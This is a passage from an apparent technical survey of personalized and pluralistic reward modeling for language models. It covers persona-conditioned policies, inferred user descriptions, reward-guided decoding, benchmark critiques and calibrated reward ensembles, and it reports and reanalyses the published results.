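*FSPO* puts a user's choices directly into the prompt and trains a policy instead of a separate reward model. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, give the policy several comparisons $C_p$ by one synthetic user, followed by a new question. Their preferred loss is a relative of DPO:

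$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,C_p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,C_p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,C_p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,C_p)}$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ grows, whereas this loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If two users want opposite answers to the same question, the policy can satisfy both only by using their earlier choices. In an extended version, the policy writes a description of the user before answering. It learns to write these descriptions from pairs in which the better one is closer to the synthetic user's actual profile.

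The training data need meaningfully different answers and users whose choices are consistent. Roleplay is the largest of the three datasets and the one on which WAPA was tested. It has 1,500 personas, with 30 for each combination of age, region and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions, some of which anyone might ask, while others concern a particular group, such as older people planning their retirement.

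To make the answers differ, Singh and colleagues had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. The average similarity in meaning between answers, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.94 to 0.96 with ordinary sampling and 0.78 with viewpoints. Using several language models as well lowered it to 0.71.

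Consistency was harder to achieve because a short profile leaves many choices open. The same persona might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a profile didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the profile that would justify it. A judge then relabeled the persona's comparisons using the finished profile. The average entropy of a label fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly from a 67/33 split to a 97/3 split.

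These personas are probably more predictable than people. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, because some overlap helps a policy apply what it learns from one persona to another. But regenerating the data also removes some of the disagreement that a pluralistic policy should preserve. They chose topics such as travel and left out questions about values, since personalized answers could reinforce political biases. Roleplay therefore can't show whether FSPO would preserve a disagreement about car-free streets.

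For synthetic users, an AI judge compared each method's answers with those of the original Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method on Roleplay | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Same loss, without past choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true profile | 90.9% |

Writing a description recovers nearly all of the benefit of knowing the profile, which is good evidence that text can describe a synthetic persona's tastes. But a policy trained without any information about the user beats the original model 72.4% of the time, so much of FSPO's lead does not come from personalization. On the other two datasets, FSPO won 91.8% to 97.8% of comparisons when explaining topics to people with different levels of education, and 80.4% when writing reviews in a familiar user's style.

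Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 real users, who first chose between pairs of answers and then judged new answers to 11 other questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained by imitation on varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. The study doesn't show how much the participants' own choices contributed to these results, because it didn't include the unpersonalized policy that did so well with the AI judge, or FSPO with another participant's choices.

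### Guessing the reason for a choice

A single choice can have many explanations. If the retiree picks the longer answer about streets, she may like long answers, or she may agree with what this one says. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) treats each explanation as a hypothesis to test. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and why, and the method discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. The method repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user. It then writes a persona from these explanations and selects the most useful past choices as examples.

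Ryan and colleagues tested this on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They kept questions that invite personal answers and comparisons on which AI judges disagreed. These are the accuracies with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Information in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Running list of facts about the user | 57.6% | 54.2% |
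| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Inferred persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| *Fine-tuned pooled reward model* | *71.5%* | *63.5%* |

The 4.4-point gain on Chatbot Arena is relative to the running list of facts. With this model, the entire gain comes from the past choices, and the persona alone did slightly worse than no information. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did benefit from a persona when it used persona-writing instructions optimized on the larger model. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena was then 61.6% with the persona and past choices, compared with 55.1% with past choices alone.

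A pooled reward model trained on thousands of ordinary comparisons was more accurate than every AI judge in the experiment. Adding personas to it raised or lowered its accuracy by about a point.

One reason may be that the personas are too general. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each inferred persona strongly matched that statement. The 70B model's personas matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time. A persona that fits a random user almost as often as its own can't do much to distinguish the retiree from the delivery driver.

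Data without persona labels can also hide disagreement, because somebody might reasonably have preferred the rejected answer. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar et al., 2025) uses a language model to describe a person who would prefer the chosen answer and another who would prefer the rejected one. When someone asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake drive, the chosen answer is a simple yes, which suits a person who values simplicity, while the rejected answer adds advice on packaging, which suits a practical planner. Given a persona written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. A doctoral student who rated a sample found the personas for rejected answers just as plausible as those for chosen answers, but expected them to describe fewer people.

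Balepur and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, putting the persona for the chosen answer in the prompt. Training on the rejected answers and their personas as well helped little, so they used those personas only as a harder test. They compared the resulting policy with one trained without personas, giving both the same persona at test time. With personas for rejected answers, an AI judge found the persona-trained policy better tailored in 46% of cases and the other policy in 27%, averaged over five tests, with the rest tied. With personas for chosen answers, the split was 40% to 32%. Training without personas seems to serve common tastes fairly well already, and personas help most with unusual ones. The AI judge is not very reliable, since it agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time, but ten students who wrote their own personas also rated the persona-trained policy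 as better tailored.

### How fast people choose

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also give a model examples of a person's choices, but describe the answers with numbers instead of text. They prove that a transformer with one linear attention layer stays wrong about some new people no matter how many of their choices it is given. This happens because the transformer averages the features of a person's choices and applies the same linear map for everyone. Choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger, and no single linear map can correct for that in everyone.

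Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that a person weighs two answers until the evidence reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. If $z$ is 1 when the person picks $y_1$ and −1 otherwise, and $t$ is the time taken, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The two averages are about 0.46 and 0.23 for a one-point lead, and 0.91 and 0.15 for a three-point lead. Their ratio rises from 2 to 6, in proportion to the lead.

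For simulated people unlike those in the training data, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. In a dataset of 42 people choosing between foods, accuracy for new people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 choices each.

Sun and colleagues prove only that one architecture can't adapt to new people from choices alone, though they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. The logistic regression in PReF can recover a person's weights from enough choices if the features are known. Response times are still useful when there are few choices, but they wouldn't help with AI judges, whose speed depends on things like text length and hardware.

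### When the description is wrong or missing

A reward model may ignore the persona description, and some training data encourage this. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) includes 10,000 training pairs in which an answer written for a persona is always preferred to one written without it. As with PERSONA, a model could learn to recognize tailored answers without checking whether they suit the given persona.

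*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment similar to the wrong-profile check. Its reward model reads a user's past choices, writes down what the user probably wants from the current answer, turns this into weighted criteria and scores both answers. In one condition, it used the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmark from *SynthesizeMe!*.

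| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM, user's own preferences | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, similar users' preferences | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Pooled | 67.2% | 63.3% |

P-GenRM clearly uses the information about the user, since its score on PRISM falls by almost eight points when it is given other people's preferences. But with the user's own preferences, it scores only two points higher than the pooled model. A large drop after a swap shows that a model relies on the description, but not that the description adds much, so researchers also need a comparison with a pooled model.

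An accurate description can also do harm if it is hard to apply. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's requirements with one written to avoid them. Without any user information, the best model reached 75.9% accuracy, partly because some personal requirements are things most people would want. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. When Ma and colleagues first converted that history into a list of requirements for the current question, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without a profile. With the user's true requirements, it was nearly perfect. Reward models can therefore follow a description well once it has been turned into requirements for the current question.

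Personas have another drawback in long-form tasks. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), all eight language models followed instructions less well when they had a persona.

### Stereotypes

The retiree's age, party and country of birth are easy to put into a profile, but they may reveal little about which answers she prefers. In a pilot test for P-GenRM, demographic details raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on PRISM from 62.4% to 63.3%, while a persona inferred from past choices raised it to 64.0%. Ryan and colleagues found that demographics helped their two smaller models by one to three points but didn't help the largest.

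A judge can also give such details too much weight. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models.

Suppose two parties of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. If party explains 10% of the variation, as in the real choices, the parties split about 66/34 and 34/66. If it explains 65%, as in the simulated choices, they split about 90/10 and 10/90. A reward model that knows only the party could predict at most about 66% of the real choices but 90% of the simulated ones. The stereotype makes the reward model look more accurate while removing most of the disagreement within each party.

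Models also sometimes understate differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that, on tasks such as rating the appearance of websites, models often simulated very similar judgments for groups whose real judgments differed substantially. Both findings could be right if models exaggerate differences on topics that people associate with identity and miss them where no familiar stereotype exists.

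Including past behavior in a persona seems to help. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), simulated shoppers predicted the results of tests on subscriptions with 0.80 accuracy when their profiles included past behavior. With demographics alone, accuracy was 0.30, below the 0.65 that the same approach achieved without personas.

A model may follow a demographic stereotype even when the profile states the person's opinion. It might, for instance, argue against car-free streets when asked to speak as a delivery driver who supports them. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models sometimes expressed attitudes associated with a demographic group instead of the position they were asked to take. Models also wrote self-descriptions for simulated people in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025),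 where the variety of the descriptions and the number of words marking group membership differed systematically between demographic groups.

Leaving demographics out of the training data doesn't fully prevent stereotyping. To avoid stereotypes, Balepur and colleagues asked for personas about interests and needs. But when they gave the trained policy the persona "The user is a black male" and asked for a memory aid for the word "venality", it suggested associating the word with dishonesty and "black snake charmers".

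Such errors are easier to find in text than in a vector. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users read and edit their descriptions. If the retiree's description said that she wants more streets closed because she is a Democrat, she could delete that sentence.

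## Whether accurate persona rewards change what the model writes

A reward model that predicts the retiree's choices is useful to her only if it changes the answers she gets. Most personal reward methods have been tested mainly on prediction. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues also examine the text that a language model writes when guided with each of several such methods.

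They consider reinforcement learning for every user too expensive and best-of-$N$ sampling too slow. They use reward-guided decoding instead, which leaves the language model unchanged and lets the persona's reward influence each token, a word or part of a word. At each step, the language model $\pi$ proposes its most probable next tokens, and the system picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

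$$\log \pi(v\mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_p(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward. Suppose the answer about car-free streets begins "Yes, but", and the language model gives "only" a probability of 50% and "exempt" a probability of 20%. The delivery driver's rewards for the two continuations are 0.2 and 1.5. With $\lambda = 1$, "exempt" scores higher, at −0.11 against −0.49 for "only". With $\lambda = 0.5$, "only" scores higher, at −0.59 against −0.86, so the driver gets the same word as everybody else.

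### Ranking answers with the decoding score

Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer has the higher total decoding score:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_p(x,y_{<t},y_t)\big]$$

This is a halfway measure. It uses the scores that steer the writing, but applies them to answers that somebody else has already written.

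The experiments cover LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL, a separate small network for each person, and a personalized form of DPO. The first dataset is TL;DR, the summaries of Reddit posts, with simple two-way preferences about style. These are the results for new users, with a reward model of 135 million parameters guiding a language model of 1.7 billion:

| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
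|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | can't guide decoding |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate networks | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None (language model alone) | | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy, so guidance can work. The other methods all ranked answers less accurately than the language model did without any reward.

The researchers compare the two columns using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of method pairs that are in the same order in both columns minus the share that are in opposite orders. The value was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. At 0.08, the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But only eight reward models have both scores, so $\tau$ can easily reach 0.3 when the rankings are unrelated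 or come out at 0.08 when they are moderately related.

Answer length can also distort policy accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in every reward. The constant doesn't affect decoding, because every candidate token gets the same one. But the total score includes one reward per token, so with $\lambda = 1$, a constant of 0.1 gives an 80-token answer a three-point advantage over a 50-token answer. The language model alone is scored by a per-token average, so some of the methods that fell below it may have done so because of answer length rather than wrong rewards.

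### PRISM and the attempt to reproduce LoRe

On PRISM's original human choices, the pooled reward model came first. The main comparison uses only one choice from each of 139 new users, because policy accuracy is expensive to compute:

| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 0.5B | Policy accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
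| PAL | 70.7% | | |
| VPL | 68.4% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.8% | 57.6% |

With 139 choices, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. On the full test set, the pooled model's reward accuracy was 64.5% and the best personalized method's was 62.7%, so the order is the same but the gap is much smaller. Rezk and colleagues describe VPL's high policy accuracy as a complete reversal of the ranking. However, VPL led the pooled model by about three choices with the smallest language model, and the pooled model was slightly ahead with the two largest.

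These figures add to the doubts about LoRe, whose ten-point lead on PRISM had already disappeared when Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results, and that a known fault in the data preparation distorted the published numbers. Their own run didn't find LoRe's advantage either, though it isn't an exact replication, because they trained a small reward model from scratch, while LoRe starts from one that is already trained.

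PReF was also at a disadvantage because it needs several people to judge the same pair, which hardly ever happened in PRISM's real conversations.

### Comparing generated titles with real ones

Ranking finished answers still doesn't show what a guided model would write. To test this, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred answer is the researcher's own title for the abstract, and the rejected one is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. An earlier version used rejected titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could detect the model's style. PERSONA may allow a similar shortcut.

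In the test, a language model writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 scores it from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the real title. The prompted methods use no reward model. They put some of the researcher's past comparisons into the prompt, chosen either at random or by retrieving the most relevant ones.

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | ROUGE-1, 3B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
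| Language model alone | | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Pooled | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Pooled, reward averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 31.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Random past comparisons in the prompt | | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past comparisons in the prompt | | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

LoRe and the pooled model differ by 19 points in reward accuracy, but the titles written under their guidance are equally close to the real ones. The pooled model that averages its reward over tokens had the highest policy accuracy of all the reward models, at 78%, but its guidance led to some of the worst titles.

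LoRe, the pooled model and a version of the separate networks score within 0.05 points of each other at every size of language model, which suggests that the rewards rarely changed a word. The way the researchers chose $\lambda$ for this dataset may explain why. They judged it partly by how close the titles were to real ones and how fluent they were, and a small $\lambda$ would score well on both. If the rewards had so little influence on the text, the similar scores don't show that reward accuracy is unimportant.

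The task also leaves little room for personal taste, because the abstract largely determines what the title must be about. A reward model given no information about the researcher can identify the right title 85% of the time based on how well it fits the abstract.

Retrieved examples did improve the titles. They beat every reward method with the 3B and 7B language models, by 1.7 and 2.9 points, but did worse than LoRe with the two smaller models. A few past titles apparently gave the larger models information that the reward models did not. That information may be the researcher's own style or the conventions of the field. Prompting with titles by a different researcher in the same field would help to separate the two.

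### When a reward model grades its own policy

Rezk and colleagues also used the reward models that guided the writing to compare the guided titles with titles from the unguided language model. The guided titles won up to 99.9% of the time, even though they were no closer to the titles people wrote.

Selection guarantees a high win rate of this kind, even if the persona dislikes every answer. For example, a reward model might give each answer an arbitrary score, unrelated to anyone's preferences. If the system draws 16 answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and has the same reward model compare it with a fresh answer, the selected answer wins unless the fresh one scores highest of all 17. Its win rate is therefore 16/17, or 94%. With 1,000 draws, it is 99.9%.

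Real reward models are better than this, but the same thing happens to their errors. Suppose half of the variation in a reward reflects what the retiree wants and the other half is independent error, with both parts roughly bell-shaped. Then only half of the reward gained by picking the highest-scoring answer is a real improvement for her. Stronger optimization raises the reward model's score further, and can make the answers worse if the largest errors are on strange answers that were absent from its training data.

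The judge therefore needs information about the persona that the reward model lacks, such as a text the person wrote, a list of what they asked for, or their own verdict. Using a different AI judge with the same profile only partly solves the problem, because it may share the reward model's stereotypes. The simulated tests of PReF have a worse problem, because their AI judge also supplied the training labels.

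### A benchmark that reports the opposite

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma et al.) avoids this circularity and is much more optimistic. It reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how good a policy will be.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. On average, a question comes with nearly five requirements for a good answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the requirements and another that avoids them. In one case, a doctoral student bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The preferred answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor, while the rejected one suggests changing the research topic and barely mentions the supervisor.

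Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues say the answers differ only in whether they meet the requirements. A reward model can therefore get some pairs right by preferring the more accurate, relevant or helpful answer.

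The reward models had no information about the user in the main test:

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |

To test what these scores predict, the researchers used six conventional reward models to improve answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In one experiment, they used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. In the other, they used its scores to train Qwen with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate AI judge with access to the user's requirements scored the results. This judge had agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs.

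The strong correlation refers to NDCG scores of 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, where 1 is a perfect ranking. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the list. With six models and the formula used here, any ranking with the best model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random ranking averages 0.70. The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2 7B first, which would happen by chance one time in six.

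Spearman's rank correlation, which gives every rank equal weight, was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about a third of the time for the first figure and a quarter of the time for the second. The correlations are low mainly because InternLM2 1.8B had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy in both experiments. Without it, the correlation for best-of-16 would be 0.70, so a single model can change the conclusion. Ma and colleagues defend the ranking by noting that each accuracy figure is based on about a thousand pairs. That makes each figure reliable, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

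Rezk and colleagues found Spearman correlations between 0.25 and 0.43 on PRISM and called them weak, whereas the other work describes similar numbers in opposite terms.

### What might explain the remaining difference

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether rewards improve the text. With best-of-16 sampling, all six reward models raised the average quality score from 0.14 for the unguided policy to between 0.18 and 0.23. The best PPO policy reached 0.33. On Pref-LaMP, however, the rewards barely improved the text.

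One possible reason is that reward-guided decoding requires scores for unfinished answers, while most reward models learn only from complete ones. A fragment such as "Yes, but only" gives them little information to score. A single badly scored token can also misdirect the rest of the answer, and policy accuracy wouldn't reveal this because it adds up the scores for a fixed text. Rezk and colleagues tested part of this explanation with GenARM, a pooled reward model trained to score individual tokens. With the 7B language model, titles guided by GenARM scored 45.2, slightly below the 45.5 for unguided titles, so token-level training didn't solve the problem. Using the same personal rewards to choose between complete titles would test the explanation more directly. The system in the PReF user study chose between complete answers, and people usually preferred the personalized one.

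The tasks may matter more. There are many good answers to a bored doctoral student but far fewer good titles for one abstract, so a reward model has more to choose from in the first task. Nobody has run the same methods on both tasks. The PRISM experiment used open questions, but it measured only how well the methods ranked existing answers.

Word overlap is a crude measure of quality because a title can suit a researcher well but share few words with the one they chose. Rezk and colleagues therefore also used BERTScore, which compares meanings. With the 7B language model, LoRe and the pooled model both scored 70.8, compared with 70.2 without guidance and 72.2 with retrieved examples. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the result, although no person or AI judge rated the titles.

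Increasing the language model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters didn't make the rewards more useful on Pref-LaMP, but the reward model stayed at 0.5 billion. Larger reward models weren't reliably better in the other experiment, where the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 produced the worst policies. Both sets of experiments used models much smaller than current frontier models, so it is hard to say how a good personal reward would affect a frontier model.

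Ma and colleagues ran PPO without the KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one. Another improved greatly on lifestyle questions but nearly collapsed on the other two subjects. Without the penalty, the ranking may depend as much on how easily a policy can exploit a reward model as on how well that reward model reflects users' requirements.

More importantly for personas, none of the six reward models received any information about the user. The PPO policies answer a question the same way whoever asks it. So the experiment tests which general reward model encourages answers that cover people's requirements, but it can't show whether a more accurate persona reward makes a policy serve that persona better.

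### Recognizing an answer that suits the persona

Guidance can also fail because the reward model can't identify which answer suits the persona. *PersonaFeedback*, by Tao, Zhu and colleagues, tests this with 8,298 pairs of answers judged by people. The researchers expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 personas and picked 200 for the benchmark. As in the PERSONA study, the evaluators were imitating someone else. Nine of them read a persona and chose the answer that would suit it better, considering both helpfulness and personalization.

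Easy pairs contrast a tailored answer with a generic or unsuitable one. In medium and hard pairs, both answers are somewhat tailored, and the evaluators agreed less on the hard ones. The researchers removed pairs with low agreement, so the benchmark measures whether a model's choices match the evaluators' shared view of the persona.

Given the persona's profile, the best 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the right answer in 79.0% of cases, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 80.0%. On questions written for a particular persona, its accuracy fell from 85% on the easy pairs to 70% on the hard ones. The easy pairs are also less informative, because picking whichever answer another reward model rated as more verbose would be right in 84% of them, compared with 61% of the hard ones.

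The effect of training on persona data follows the same pattern. Tao and colleagues first trained small reward models on general helpfulness data, then added the 10,000 training pairs in which the tailored answer always wins. These are the accuracies on the persona-specific questions:

| Reward model | Training data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General | 33.6% | 61.6% | 54.7% |
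| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General and persona | 85.9% | 68.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | General | 59.6% | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | General and persona | 88.7% | 71.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2B | General | 71.7% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 2B | General and persona | 88.5% | 71.5% | 61.0% |

The gains are 17 to 52 percentage points on the easy pairs but only 2 to 4 on the hard ones. This supports the suspicion that such training pairs mostly teach a reward model to recognize tailored answers, and teach it much less about which tailored answer fits the persona.

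Retrieval helped less here than on Pref-LaMP. Chat models given stored content that matched the persona's interests did about as well as those given no information about the persona, while those given the written profile did better. A researcher's past titles show directly what the next one might look like, but a saved article about weight loss is little help in working out what its reader should eat after skiing.

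*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that learned reward models' scores correlated only modestly with human ratings of personalization. One difficulty is that more tailoring isn't always better. When a *PersonaFeedback* persona asked for an action film, the evaluators rejected an answer that mentioned his fixed-gear bike, game sketches and physics notebook. A reward model that has learned to detect persona details would probably give that answer a high score, and a policy trained with that reward model would write more answers like it.

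## Training for the spread of views in a population

Most of the methods so far try to work out what one persona or group wants. A developer can instead train a model to match the share of the whole population that holds each view. This suits a system that usually knows nothing about the person asking.

### Reward models that vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small ensemble. Each reward model $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, the weights add up to one, and each model votes for the answer it scores higher. The predicted share of people who prefer $y_1$ is the total weight of the models that vote for it:

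$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if model $j$ votes for $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. If $p^*$ is the true share, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and over pairs of answers from the starting model.

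Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer in a pair. A single reward model can pick only one answer, so if it picks the first, its predicted share is 100% and its squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Three equally weighted models that split two to one in favor of the first answer predict 67%, for an error of about 0.001. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could match this pair exactly, but the same weights must also fit every other pair.

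A Bradley-Terry model can also predict 70% for one pair, but in the earlier example with three answers, all its predictions were wrong. Two reward models with weighted votes get all three shares right. One, with weight 0.6, ranks broad expansion (A) over exemptions (B) over current access for cars (C); the other, with weight 0.4, ranks B over C over A.

### How large the ensemble has to be

An ensemble with one reward function per person would be perfectly calibrated, as long as everyone's choices follow some reward function, but it would be far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the population. The reason is the same as in polling. If a developer picks $k$ people at random and uses their reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$,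 which is at most $1/(4k)$. So some ensemble of 25 has an error of 0.01 or less.

Finding a perfect ensemble is much harder. Even with one prompt, a fixed list of $m$ answers and exactly known shares, no efficient algorithm can always find one unless P = NP, although one with about $m^2$ reward functions always exists. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any population could produce a given table of shares, which is an NP-hard problem.

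A calibrated ensemble might also contain a reward model that favors things almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues give each model a disagreement score, the chance that it and a random person prefer different answers in a random pair. A model is an outlier if its score is far above the lowest achievable one. They prove a limit on how much removing outliers can increase a well-calibrated ensemble's error, but the limit is loose. For an ensemble with an error of 0.0001, one version of the theorem sets the cutoff at 11 times the lowest score plus 0.12. Removing the outliers could then raise the error to about 0.012.

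A cutoff like this excludes only models that contradict a near-consensus. If every pair splits 70/30, the lowest possible score is 0.3, and a model that always sides with the minority scores 0.7, far below the cutoff. Pluralism requires keeping that model, but the theorem doesn't rule out a harmful view that a sizable minority holds.

### Building it one model at a time

The practical method adds reward models in stages:

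1. Train the first reward model on the share of people who preferred each answer, keeping the minority votes that many datasets discard.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
3. Train a new reward model on these remaining errors, and leave the earlier models unchanged.
4. Refit all the weights and repeat.

If 70% of people prefer the first answer and the first model votes for it, the remaining error is −0.3. The second model's loss is the squared difference between this error and $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. Because the sigmoid can't go below zero, training pushes the second model toward the other answer.

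Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several judgments per pair and trained eight reward models on each, starting from Llama 3 8B. People made the judgments in three of the datasets, and ten existing reward models made them in the fourth, PersonalLLM. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model, which always votes with the majority. The gains leveled off at around six models.

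Beating the best single reward model is easier than it sounds. An ensemble that gives equal weight to a reward model and its exact opposite uselessly predicts 50/50 for every pair, yet it beats the best single model whenever the majority's average share is below 75%. That average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so the results on those datasets don't show that the ensembles learned which pairs divide people. The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit summaries (84%) are better evidence, because always predicting 50/50 would not beat the best single model there.

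Using few raters also adds noise. With four raters and a true split of 70/30, even a perfect ensemble has a measured error of about 0.05. An AI judge that plays 100 personas would reduce this to 0.002, so persona-labeled data suit the method well if the personas represent the population.

Halpern and colleagues also had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed within every ensemble, though they differed least for the Reddit summaries. They didn't train policies on the rewards.

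### Groups that the shares can't reveal

The method uses only the share of votes for each answer and doesn't need to know who cast them. Halpern and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But without labels, the true groups are unrecoverable, because different populations can produce exactly the same shares. Here are two invented ones:

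| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| 2 | A, C, B | B, C, A | A 50%, B 50% |

Every pair of answers splits 50/50 in both populations, so an ensemble that copies the first population is also perfectly calibrated for the second. Yet half of the ensemble's weight is on a reward model that ranks current access for cars first, which nobody in the second population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right first choices among three or more answers.

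The same problem arises across questions. If half of a city wants more car-free streets and half wants higher parking fees, the shares don't show whether the two halves are the same people, but persona labels would.

Training one policy on each reward model produces a set of policies, which a developer can use in three ways:

- Ask every policy, then list the answers or combine them into one, which aims at viewpoint coverage.
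- Give each user the policy closest to their stated preference, which aims at steerability.
- Pick a policy at random according to the weights, which aims at a distributional match over many requests.

Picking a policy at random keeps the minority's answer even under strong optimization. In the 60/40 example, one policy converges on A and the other on B, so users still see A in about 60% of answers and B in about 40%. The steerable option requires more work because the reward models have no descriptions. With persona labels, a developer could give each persona the policy whose reward model best predicts that persona's past choices.

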